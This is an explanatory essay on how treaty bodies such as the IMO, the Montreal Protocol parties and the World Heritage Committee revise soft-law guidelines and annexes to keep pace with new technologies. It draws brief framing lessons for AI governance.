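# How Treaty Bodies Adapt Soft-Law Guidelines to New Technologies, and the Lessons for AI

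## Treaty bodies, guidelines and the ways a treaty can change

A treaty is a written agreement between states. It binds only the states that accept it, usually by ratification, the formal step by which a government takes on the treaty's obligations. In many countries, ratification needs a vote in parliament. Ratifying a treaty often takes years, and so does changing its text later. The negotiators of many modern treaties therefore also create a permanent organ, called a treaty body, to run, interpret or supervise the agreement.

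Some treaty bodies consist of states. The best known is the Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of every state that has joined a treaty, such as the annual climate summits. Others consist of independent experts, like the committees that supervise the UN human rights treaties. Together they produce texts that rank below the treaty itself, including operational guidelines, resolutions, recommendations and interpretive comments. Parliaments do not ratify these texts, and most are soft law, meaning written international commitments or guidance that are not legally binding in themselves. Treaty bodies use them, among other things, to settle how a rule from 1972 or 1992 applies to a technology its drafters had never heard of.

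Governments have so far also handled artificial intelligence mostly through soft law, using principles and declarations that nobody ratifies, and AI companies have added their own safety commitments. The older treaties provide several decades of evidence on how well such texts work as technology changes.

### Why negotiators leave the detail to a treaty body

Whaling is an early example of why governments put a treaty's detailed rules in an annex that a commission can amend. In the 1920s factory ships let crews hunt far from any land station, and catches rose steeply. As the International Court of Justice recounted in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), governments responded with a convention in 1931 that licensed vessels but did not limit the total catch. A 1937 agreement added closed seasons and closed areas, and governments then amended it with three protocols. The 1946 convention instead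 put all the substantive rules on stocks and catches in an annex called the Schedule, which a commission with one member per government could amend. Dean Acheson, then acting US Secretary of State, told the opening session that the aim was an "effective administrative machinery for the modification of these regulations". The commission has amended the Schedule many times since.

Environmental negotiators took up the same idea in the early 1970s, and the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species was the first to use the name Conference of the Parties (COP). Rioseco, in *Conferences of the Parties beyond international environmental law* (2023), found at least ten such bodies outside the environmental field in treaties concluded since about 2000, on subjects from cluster munitions to doping in sport. He explains that these bodies write so much because their treaties are loosely worded,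 often on purpose. The tobacco convention, for instance, requires states to protect their health policies from the interests of the tobacco industry, but the article contains almost nothing on how to do so. The COP has to supply the detail because it is the only body in which all the parties meet.

Guidelines also suit subjects where the science is unsettled. Jörg Polakiewicz, then legal adviser to the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, made this case in a 2021 talk, *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century*. He argued that non-binding recommendations are easier to draft than conventions, take effect for every member at once, and can be replaced by a new recommendation. The organisation's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, has adopted close to a thousand. Many concern biomedicine, data protection or new technologies, including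 recommendations on search engines in 2012, big data in 2017 and algorithmic systems in 2020. Some serve as trial runs for treaties, as when recommendations on genetic testing and medical research in the early 1990s were followed by a binding convention on biomedicine in 1997.

### Six routes, from slowest to fastest

A treaty can change in at least six ways. Their speed depends mainly on what a state has to do before the change applies to it.

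| Route | Who decides | Usual majority | Effect on a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | The parties, then each government by ratification | Whatever the treaty sets; by default two-thirds at a conference | None unless it ratifies |
| Protocol | The COP adopts it, then each state chooses whether to join | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds or three-quarters | None unless it joins |
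| Tacit acceptance | A body of states parties | Commonly two-thirds | Binds it unless it objects by the deadline; enough objections stop the change for everyone |
| Annex change | A body of states parties | Two-thirds or three-quarters | Usually binds it unless it objects; a few treaties allow no opt-out |
| COP decision | The COP | Consensus in practice; the fallback runs from simple majority to three-quarters | Applies to it at once, but seldom as binding law |
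| Expert interpretation | Independent experts | The committee's own vote; states have none | Does not bind it, though courts may give it weight |

The ordering is rough, and the rows overlap: many annexes change by tacit acceptance.

A formal amendment is a change to the treaty text that binds only after states accept it. The default rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 40, every party has a right to take part in deciding on a proposed amendment and in negotiating it. An amendment does not bind a party that stays out, so two versions of a treaty can be in force for decades. Unless it says otherwise, a state that joins later becomes a party to the new version, and also to the old version in its dealings with states that never accepted the change.

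A treaty amendment can take so long to enter into force that the period it covers is almost over. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, needed new emission targets for 2013 to 2020. The parties adopted them as the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

A protocol is a separate treaty attached to a parent treaty. It binds only the states that join it, so a willing group can take on new obligations without changing those of other states. The tobacco COP adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012, which entered into force in September 2018. By January 2023 it had 66 parties, compared with more than 180 for the convention.

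Under tacit acceptance, a change to a treaty enters into force on a set date unless enough states object. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by the change, which it would not be under a formal amendment. Shipping treaties made this method common.

Annex changes often work in a similar way, except that each state can opt out and objections cannot block the change for everyone. Under the whaling convention, an amendment to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the votes cast and then binds every party except those that maintain an objection. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected in time, so the moratorium did not apply to it. Japan withdrew the objection in 1986 (under threat of American trade sanctions, according to Australia), and the moratorium applied to it after the 1986–87 season. The next season it began killing whales under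 research permits, which the convention exempts. An opt-out keeps reluctant states inside a treaty, but the state whose conduct matters most may be the one that uses it.

Most guidelines are adopted by COP decision, which needs no further act by any government. The treaty itself often doesn't set the voting rule. Rioseco compared four COPs and found that each had fixed the majority for guidelines or other substantive decisions in its own rules of procedure. The tobacco COP needs consensus, or three-quarters if consensus fails. The anti-corruption and cluster munitions bodies need two-thirds if consensus fails. At UNESCO's convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, a simple majority of the parties present can adopt operational guidelines for all parties. All four bodies had acted by consensus in the decisions he examined.

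Expert interpretation is the fastest route because no state takes part in the decision. A committee supervising a human rights treaty votes on its reading and publishes it. Polakiewicz observed that such committees tend towards a "dynamic approach" that can go beyond what governments expected when they created them. Their readings are not binding, but the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the interpretation of the UN Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by that treaty's expert committee.

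Some committees sound like expert bodies but are made up of government representatives, and their interpretations of a treaty carry a different authority from those of experts. In 2001 the monitoring group of the Council of Europe's 1989 Anti-Doping Convention decided, in a one-sentence resolution, that the phrase "relevant international sports organisations" included the World Anti-Doping Agency, which had not existed when the treaty was drafted.

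### What weight a guideline carries in law

A non-binding guideline can still affect how a court interprets a treaty. Under Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties on what the treaty means or how to apply it, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. Judges must therefore take into account a guideline that records such an agreement.

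The question of when it does so went to the International Law Commission, a group of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly to codify international law. The Commission answered it in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which contains thirteen conclusions and a long commentary. The UN General Assembly (2019) annexed the conclusions to a resolution of the same title and encouraged states to circulate them, so the conclusions are soft law too.

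According to the Commission, an agreement about a treaty's meaning need not be legally binding to count, but the parties must have a common understanding that they know of and accept. A COP decision qualifies in so far as it expresses "agreement in substance" between the parties, whatever the procedure used to adopt it. Many decisions do not qualify because they only offer states a range of practical options. The clearer and more specific the text, the more weight it has.

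Pronouncements by expert bodies carry less legal weight. They may prompt an agreement between states or refer to an existing one. A state's silence about an expert committee's reading of a treaty is not presumed to be acceptance, though in other contexts silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for some reaction.

The Commission also set an outer limit. It presumes that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it, and it says the possibility of changing a treaty through practice alone "has not been generally recognized". The limit is less firm than it sounds, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. Under the ordinary meaning of the 1944 civil aviation convention, a charter flight does not appear to need permission to land on the way to its destination. States have long demanded permission anyway, and the general view now is that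 the convention requires it. It is hard to say whether this is an interpretation of the convention or an amendment to it.

*Whaling in the Antarctic* tested the rule on a state that had not agreed. Australia sued Japan over its Antarctic research whaling. The convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that, read with the whaling commission's resolutions, this provision allowed killing only where no other method would work. It relied on a 1986 resolution and later guidelines that had consensus support, and on a stricter 1995 resolution that lacked it. Japan replied that resolutions are recommendations.

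The International Court of Justice rejected Australia's reading on two grounds. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all parties, including Japan, so they could not be a subsequent agreement. Those adopted by consensus asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible, but did not require lethal methods to be a last resort. However, the Court added that parties have a duty to cooperate with the commission and so should give "due regard" to its recommendations. Japan lost the case on other grounds as well, but this duty mattered to the outcome because the judges also faulted Japan for doing little to examine non-lethal alternatives.

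Eleven years later, in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice considered decisions to which nobody had objected. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits its parties to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. At Glasgow in 2021 the parties resolved, in a COP decision, to pursue the 1.5°C limit, and they repeated this in 2023. The Court held that these decisions expressed agreement in substance and were subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a). It therefore treated 1.5°C as the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal", although no state had ratified any change to the 2015 text.

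The opinion also says that a COP decision can gain force more directly, when the treaty provides for it. Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement requires states to supply certain information about their climate plans in accordance with COP decisions, so COP decisions about that information are binding. The Court considered that later decisions under a framework convention "interpret or give substance to" its obligations and do not modify them. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but national courts and negotiators will cite this one for a long time.

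A rule's legal weight is separate from its enforcement, which means any consequence for not following it, from public reporting to suspension, trade measures or fines. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, after a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or terminate it in relation to the offender. A material breach requires violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, so ignoring a guideline will rarely qualify. The usual consequences are milder. For example, the parties to the cluster munitions convention attached indicators to each of the fifty actions in their 2021 plan, and a report after each meeting sets out states' progress. Stronger pressure tends to come from outside the treaty, as the threat of American sanctions over whaling did, if Australia's account is right.

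### Two kinds of drift

Guidelines can depart from their treaty, or they can become outdated as the world changes. Suppose a 1985 convention protects a seabird colony, and its guidelines forbid boats within 500 metres of the nests. By 2015, tour operators are flying camera drones along the cliffs. They break no rule, but the birds are no better off than they would be without the convention. This is drift by inaction, in which the text stays the same while technology changes what it covers or achieves.

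Suppose the parties do keep revising. First they let research boats through, then licensed tour boats, and then they cut the distance to 100 metres for any operator with an observer on board. Each change has a decent argument behind it, but after the third, the guidelines allow most of what the drafters wanted to stop. This is drift by revision, in which successive revisions move the guidelines away from what the treaty first required. The guidelines can also drift in the other direction if the parties extend them to fishing, then to shipping lanes, then to building on the coast, until states have duties that none of them accepted in 1985.

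Drafters can protect against the drones by writing the rule around its purpose and banning any disturbance of nesting birds, whatever the means. Lawyers call this technological neutrality. Somebody must then decide what counts as disturbance, and that job goes to the treaty body, which may let the rule's meaning drift as it revises its guidelines. The law limits this only loosely. In the whaling case the Court accepted that amendments and recommendations may favour one of a treaty's objectives over another, here conservation over hunting, but held that they cannot alter its object and purpose. When a treaty has two purposes, its treaty body can therefore shift the balance between them considerably.

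### The dispute over consent

International law rests on the idea that a state has only the treaty obligations it agreed to. People have long argued about whether guidelines are consistent with that idea.

Defenders of guidelines argue that a treaty must be able to adapt. During the International Law Commission's final debate on its conclusions in 2018, one of its members, Yacouba Cissé, called subsequent agreements and practice an expression of the "dynamic nature" of international law and of its ability to adapt to states' changing needs, according to the Commission's record of the meeting. On this view, a state consents once, at ratification, to the treaty's procedures as well as its text, so a government that joins a convention whose COP can write guidelines should expect it to write some. Without guidelines, each government could interpret a clause like the one on tobacco industry interference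 as it liked.

Critics answer that consenting to a procedure is different from consenting to everything it produces. They can point to guidelines that ask for more than the treaty does. Under the UN Convention against Corruption, states must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official, but they need only consider making it a crime for the official to accept the bribe. The treaty's conference later encouraged states to criminalise both, and the parliaments that had approved the treaty had no say in the addition. Rioseco describes the change as raising the level of commitment, and notes that a COP that adds to or modifies obligations may be making law without the power to do so.

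Much of the disagreement is about how far a non-binding text constrains states in practice. Critics would have little to complain about if guidelines were only advice, but once states must report against a guideline, it becomes what Rioseco calls the "official" way to comply. Polakiewicz quotes Hartmut Hillgenberg, a former German legal adviser, as saying that the gap between a treaty and a political commitment is "not as great to a politician as is often thought".

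The two rulings let a wary government protect itself by refusing its support at the time and on the record. That worked for Japan on the meaning of the research exemption. But it is hard for a small delegation, which has to notice that a paragraph in a long decision might one day count as interpretation. A government that joined the Glasgow consensus as a political gesture learned four years later that it had helped to interpret a treaty. The critics seem to be right about that, but the alternative is harder for them to defend, because sending each change back for ratification leads to delays like the Doha Amendment's.

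The Council of Europe's statute requires a unanimous vote for recommendations, but in 1994 the governments made a gentleman's agreement that no delegation would insist on unanimity once two-thirds were in favour. As a rough counterpart, a government that cannot or will not apply a recommendation may record a "reservation" to it, a term that strictly belongs to treaties. Ireland recorded reservations to a 1987 recommendation on police use of personal data, and withdrew some of them in 1998 after changing its own law. The same recommendation had meanwhile become binding on some states, because the parties to the Schengen border convention promised to meet its standard. Polakiewicz thinks reservations should stay rare, since wide use would undermine the text for everyone, and would rather governments raised their objections during drafting.

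## 1974 to 2026: Shipping and ozone rules that change without new ratification

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on merchant ship safety. The 1960 version entered into force in 1965. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to it between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force.

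i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960* reproduces the amendment clause, under which a change took effect twelve months after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. In IMO's *Conventions*, an overview of its treaties, the agency explains why that was so hard. As more states joined a convention, a change required more acceptances, usually more than it had taken to bring the convention into force. If a treaty took effect with 25 parties and later had 90, a new rule on lifeboats needed 60 governments to act. A government that had voted for the rule still had to take it through its own procedures, and lost nothing by leaving it in a drawer. In 1974 governments gave up on the old text and adopted a new convention. It contained all six sets of amendments and a different way of making the next ones.

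### How tacit acceptance works at sea

The new method was tacit acceptance. Article VIII of the 1974 convention, reproduced in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, sets out the steps. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) gives the dates for a recent example, a set of amendments introducing a new digital radio system that ships use to exchange data.

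1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO's Secretary-General sends it to all IMO members and all parties at least six months before the debate. The radio amendments went out in letters of 29 September and 7 October 2025.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee, enlarged to include any parties that are not IMO members, adopts the amendment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be there. In May 2026, 125 governments took part and adopted the radio amendments unanimously.
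3. The amendment counts as accepted two years after the Secretary-General notifies the parties, unless the committee sets another period of at least a year. For the radio system it chose 1 July 2027.
4. Until that date, any government may object. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. SOLAS has about 170 parties, so it would take nearly 60 governments to reach a third.
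5. Otherwise the amendment enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected. For the radio system that means 1 January 2028.

The whole sequence takes 27 months, about 19 of them after the vote. The IMO says amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force.

A government that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and other parties must still recognise its ships' certificates. If it objects outright, other parties may disregard those certificates on the matter in question. Certificates show foreign port inspectors that a ship meets the standard, and an inspector with clear grounds for doubt can stop a ship from sailing until it is safe. For a country whose ships trade abroad, the opt-out is therefore less useful than it appears.

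The fast route covers only the technical annex, except for its first chapter. Changes to that chapter and to the convention's articles still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. IMO also slows most SOLAS changes by grouping them into a four-year cycle, so that shipowners don't face new rules every year. The code on dangerous goods is exempt from this cycle, and governments may apply its latest changes a year early.

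IMO cannot enforce these rules. Enforcement falls to the state where a ship is registered and, within limits, to the ports it visits. National law can also lag behind the treaty. A SOLAS duty to report containers lost at sea took effect internationally on 1 January 2026. A UK government notice, *Upcoming SOLAS Chapter V amendment*, explains that British regulations were meant to pick up treaty changes automatically but did not capture this one, and that the government expected new regulations to be in force by the end of the year.

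### Two speeds in the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. A non-binding UN action plan followed in 1977, and a binding agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. Its first controls were modest, requiring developed countries to halve their CFC consumption from 1986 levels by 1998, according to a US government history, *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

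The negotiators expected the science to change and gave the parties two ways to respond. Under Article 2(9), the parties can make an "adjustment", which changes the limits or deadlines for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the UN notifies them, and nobody can opt out. Controlling a new chemical requires an "amendment", which binds only the states that ratify it.

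The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds of adjustments. The programme's *Amendments* lists five amendments, four of which the parties agreed at the same meetings as adjustments.

| Meeting | Adjustments to chemicals already listed | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Added more CFCs and two solvents |
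| Copenhagen, November 1992 | CFCs, halons and the two solvents | Added HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs) and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Vienna, December 1995 | All the main groups, including HCFCs and methyl bromide | None |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Methyl bromide and older chemicals | Required licences for trade |
| Beijing, November–December 1999 | Methyl bromide and older chemicals | Added one chemical and limits on HCFC production |
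| Montreal, September 2007 | HCFCs | None |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None | Added HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |
| Quito, November 2018 | HCFCs | None |

At the London meeting, the parties adjusted the protocol to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, where the 1987 text had only halved it. The US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* dates that agreement to 29 June 1990 and its entry into force to 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The London Amendment, from the same meeting, did not enter into force until 1992, which was still quick because it needed only twenty ratifications. A bigger difference than speed is that an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

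Adjustments can also loosen a rule. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the official notice of the Quito decision, concerns HCFCs, which developed countries were about to give up except for a small allowance for servicing old cooling equipment. The parties kept the allowance the same size but extended it to fire protection equipment, rocket engine manufacture and some burn treatments. These small exceptions are hardly drift by revision, but the same power would allow bigger ones.

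Expert panels supply the evidence for these decisions. Under Article 6 the parties must reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and must convene the panels at least a year before each reassessment. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss, and a third whether substitutes exist and what they cost. The third panel takes many of its experts from industry. They have an obvious conflict of interest, but they also know whether a replacement solvent works. The parties, not the panels, set the limits. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* records that the parties acted "on the basis of assessments".

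Enforcement starts gently but can lead to penalties. UNEP dates the non-compliance procedure, and the Implementation Committee that runs it, to 1992. A government can report another's breach or its own. The ten-party committee looks for a solution and reports to the full meeting, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a party's treaty privileges, including those on trade and funding. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. The parties restricted its exports and backed international funding to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

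Factors other than the voting rule also contributed to this record. The protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, and a fund, permanent since 1993, pays developing countries' costs. Substitutes for CFCs arrived quickly, and a few large companies made most of them. In practice, the parties have adjusted the controls by consensus, so their power to outvote a large, determined opponent is largely untested.

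### Autonomous ships: voluntary first

SOLAS assumes that a ship has a master and a watch on the bridge. IMO's safety committee took up autonomous ships in 2017, issued interim guidelines for trials in 2019 and adopted a full code in May 2026. The term "autonomous ships" covers ships with automated systems and a crew on board, ships steered from shore and ships that make their own decisions. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes the code as a non-mandatory supplement to SOLAS for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, in effect since 1 July 2026.

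IMO (2026) announced that the code would stay voluntary for at least two years so that governments could test it. The main reason was a lack of experience, as the rules on remote operators show. An international convention sets training and watchkeeping standards for seafarers, but it is unclear how far these apply to somebody steering a ship from an office. The code lets each government decide whether to apply the standards to remote staff and whether to treat the control centre as an extension of the bridge. One delegation argued in committee that nobody yet had enough experience to settle the question. The committee agreed to put general provisions in the voluntary code, write guidance during a trial period called the experience-building phase, and set mandatory standards later.

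Other delegations worried that firm rules would hold back a changing technology, or said that many developing countries lacked the expertise to oversee such ships. The Cook Islands asked what would happen to seafarers' jobs. The countries running trials did much of the drafting. China wrote the draft certificates, and Japan, Norway, Russia and South Korea submitted papers on the trial period. One Sea, an association of companies developing autonomous shipping, asked for strict deadlines.

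The voluntary period is useful only if governments collect comparable evidence, but the committee's working group ran out of time to design a system for that. The code therefore took effect without an agreed form for reporting experience, and the committee postponed the work to its December 2026 session.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The code would then take effect fifteen years after the committee took up the subject, with tacit acceptance accounting for only the last eighteen months. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, probably because a code that misses the 2032 slot would normally wait four years for the next one.

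### The net-zero framework: a fast procedure with powerful opponents

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol left greenhouse gases from international shipping to the IMO, which issued voluntary efficiency guidelines for ships in 2009 and adopted binding rules in 2011. The binding rules passed by 49 votes to 5 and entered into force in 2013 by tacit acceptance. China and Saudi Arabia voted against them, so large states can lose under this procedure.

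In 2023 IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050. In April 2025 its environment committee voted 63 to 16 to approve the Net-Zero Framework for meeting that target. The framework set two levels of target for the emissions intensity of ships' fuel from 2028 to 2035. Ships that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units", at $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide for failing the easier target, and the money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries. The framework was an amendment to IMO's pollution convention, which also uses tacit acceptance, and would have entered into force in 2027.

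The framework first needed formal adoption by two-thirds of the parties voting. Before the October 2025 session, the US government threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. An adjournment needs only a simple majority, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

For much of 2026 the framework seemed to be recovering. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported in September that it was largely intact despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. University College London researchers quoted in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) said that most of the states that spoke at a working group in late November still backed the original design, but that adoption the following week was unlikely.

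On 4 December 2026 the environment committee closed without resuming the adjourned session, and governments agreed instead on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two levels with a single emissions target, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. The outline gives no figures for the target. Shipping companies could also comply by investing in decarbonisation projects and keeping the returns, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. One delegate pointed out that companies that choose their own investments will favour profitable ones, and that small island states will probably be the last to benefit. The rules would enter into force in 2029, with compliance starting in 2030.

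Tacit acceptance did not help the framework's supporters, because it only removes the wait after adoption. It may even have made adoption harder. Under ordinary ratification, a hostile government can let others adopt a text and then ignore it. Objecting to the framework after adoption would have done the United States little good, because few merchant ships fly its flag and American importers would still have paid higher freight rates on foreign ships. Its best chance was to stop the vote. Even if adopted, the framework might still have been blocked, since Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, close to the half needed to block an amendment.

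It is also debatable whether a carbon price belonged on the fast route. The ozone parties use adjustments to tighten controls they have already accepted, and require ratification for new kinds of obligation. The framework would have created a charge and an international fund, which is a much bigger step than a new radio standard. But ratification would have let the main opponents stay out, and a carbon price that covers only some fleets encourages owners to re-register their ships elsewhere.

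IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision would complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since IMO depends on governments to apply its rules. Supporters also probably lacked a two-thirds majority, since they could not defeat the adjournment in October 2025. But waiting has not yet produced unity, and it gave opponents much of what they wanted.

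The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, was disappointed too. It wants a global rule in force by 2029 to replace regional charges like the EU's, which ships have paid since 2024. Negotiations on the new text resume in April 2027, but Tonga has warned that the remaining differences may be insurmountable by then. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, has said that island states are prepared to take the dispute to another forum, and Carbon Brief gives the International Court of Justice as an example.

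## 1977 to 2026: The World Heritage Operational Guidelines

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the World Heritage Convention in 1972 to protect natural and cultural sites of exceptional importance. Unlike the shipping and ozone treaties, the convention does not let its parties change binding rules without a new round of ratification. UNESCO's General Conference may formally amend the text but has never done so. Governments have instead kept the convention current through its Operational Guidelines, which set out how a site gets onto the World Heritage List, what its government must do to look after it, and how it can be removed.

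### Who rewrites the guidelines

The World Heritage Committee, a group of 21 states that all the parties elect, has the power to revise the guidelines. UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the World Heritage Convention* (2023) lists revising them among the Committee's main functions. The convention requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, so fourteen governments could change the rules for the more than 190 that have joined. The Committee usually decides by consensus, but a consensus of 21 states is not a subsequent agreement between all the parties.

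The Committee wrote the first version at its opening session in June 1977. It had 28 paragraphs. There have been more than twenty revisions since, and the guidelines now run to about 290 paragraphs plus annexes. Since 2015 the Committee has rarely let more than two years pass without a new edition. These are the main changes:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1977 | First text |
| 1992 | New category of "cultural landscapes" |
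| 1994 | First mention of local people's part in nominations |
| 2005 | Complete reorganisation, with one list of ten selection criteria in place of separate lists for culture and nature |
| 2015 | Encouragement to show that Indigenous peoples consent to a nomination |
| 2019 | Consent becomes a requirement |
| 2021 | New compulsory first step, a desk review of each candidate site by expert advisers |

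The most recent rewrite went before the Committee in Busan, South Korea, in July 2026. According to UNESCO's *Provisional Timetable of the 48th session of the World Heritage Committee* (2026), the rewrite covered the chapter and annex on periodic reporting, under which governments report on their sites every six years.

### From monuments to landscapes

To be added to the List, a site must have "outstanding universal value", a phrase the convention uses repeatedly but never defines. The guidelines define it as significance so exceptional that it crosses national boundaries and matters to present and future generations of all humanity. They also state that the List is not meant for every site of great interest.

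The drafters of the 1972 convention thought of cultural heritage as monuments, groups of buildings and sites. Disko and Dorough (2023), in *We are not in Geneva on the Human Rights Council*, argue that this notion came out of a European tradition of monuments, and that the convention's split between cultural and natural heritage makes no sense to Indigenous peoples, who see the two as one. The Committee responded to these limits in 1992 by creating a category for cultural landscapes. It based the category on a phrase in Article 1, which includes the "combined works of nature and of man" among cultural sites. The category covers designed gardens, land that farming has shaped over centuries, and places that people value for their religious, artistic or cultural associations, where physical traces of human culture "may be insignificant or even absent". In 1993 the Committee applied it to Tongariro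 in New Zealand, a group of volcanoes already on the List for their geology, to recognise what the mountains mean to Māori.

The drafters are unlikely to have had a mountain without buildings in mind when they defined cultural heritage. But their definition can be read to include one, and the Committee published that reading for every government to see. In 1994 it adopted a Global Strategy to fill gaps in the List, though Europe still had 47% of the sites in 2022. The List has grown from twelve sites in 1978 to 1,273 after the Busan session, according to Guangming Online's *25 new properties added to UNESCO World Heritage List* (2026). The guidelines set no limit on the total.

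### From a rejected council to a consent rule

Indigenous peoples had no part in drafting the convention, and for decades the guidelines did not mention them. The 1994 edition called the participation of "local people" in nominations essential and asked for the "full approval" of local communities where the site was a cultural landscape. The 2005 edition encouraged governments to involve a long list of interested parties. Disko and Dorough point out that none of these passages mentioned rights or created a procedure governments had to follow.

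In 2000, Indigenous representatives met in Cairns, Australia, alongside the Committee's session. Delegates from Australia, Canada and New Zealand proposed a World Heritage Indigenous Peoples Council of Experts to advise the Committee on sites within Indigenous peoples' ancestral lands. UNESCO staff helped develop the proposal, including Titchen (2002), whose talk appears in *Cultural Heritage and Sacred Sites*. The Committee rejected it in December 2001. Members had raised doubts about the council's funding and legal status, and some questioned whether "indigenous peoples" was a meaningful category in every region.

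Eighteen years later, a Committee also made up of governments adopted a consent rule. Before that, in July 2007, the Committee had made the role of communities one of its strategic objectives, on New Zealand's initiative. Two months later, the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which gave campaigners an agreed text to hold UNESCO to. The declaration includes the standard of free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a people agrees without pressure, before the decision, and knowing what it involves. It also calls on UN agencies to promote its provisions.

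Other international bodies then urged UNESCO or the Committee to act as well. Forest Peoples Programme's call to action, *World Heritage and Indigenous Peoples* (2012), lists appeals from the UN General Assembly, three UN bodies on Indigenous rights, the African human rights commission and the congress of the conservation union IUCN. The organization's supporting *Annexes to World Heritage and Indigenous Peoples* (2012) group these appeals into five demands: revised guidelines, a participatory body, a consent procedure, better access to information, and redress for past wrongs.

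The guidelines were revised in 2015 and again in 2019, and the second revision required what had previously only been encouraged. Governments "shall consult and cooperate in good faith" with the peoples concerned to obtain their consent before putting a site on their Tentative List, the national list from which nominations must come. When they nominate the site, they "shall demonstrate, as appropriate," that they obtained consent. ICOMOS's *A shift towards rights-based approaches in the Operational Guidelines* lists five paragraphs in which the word "rights" appeared.

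Indigenous representatives had created their own organisation, the International Indigenous Peoples' Forum on World Heritage, in 2017. The forum was not an organ of the convention, so creating it did not require a Committee vote, but it also lacks the formal advisory standing that the 2001 proposal would have given an Indigenous council.

The consent rule has gaps. "As appropriate" leaves room for a government to decide that the rule does not apply, and some governments deny that they have Indigenous peoples at all. The rule also applies to new candidates, while the worst disputes often concern parks that have been on the List for decades. For those sites, the guidelines ask only for redress mechanisms "when appropriate". Redress is still under discussion, and IIPFWH (2025), the outcome document of the forum's January 2024 workshop in Geneva, cites the duty of states to provide it. Disko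 and Dorough conclude that exclusion and rights violations continue at many sites, and they attribute much of the problem to the convention being run by governments rather than independent experts.

### The advisers and how often the Committee overrules them

Two expert organisations do have a formal place, because the convention names them. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS), an association of heritage professionals, evaluates cultural nominations. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, evaluates natural ones. A third adviser, ICCROM, concentrates on training and does not evaluate nominations.

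Evaluation takes more than a year. The advisers send somebody to inspect the site, commission desk reviews, compare the site with similar places elsewhere and put the file to a panel. ICOMOS also sent each government an interim report by the end of December 2025 for nominations due in 2026. The advisers' work continues after a site joins the List. IUCN co-drafted nearly 50 reports on the condition of existing sites for the Busan session, according to its *Key messages* (2026). The advisers have no vote, but they can therefore shape almost everything the Committee reads.

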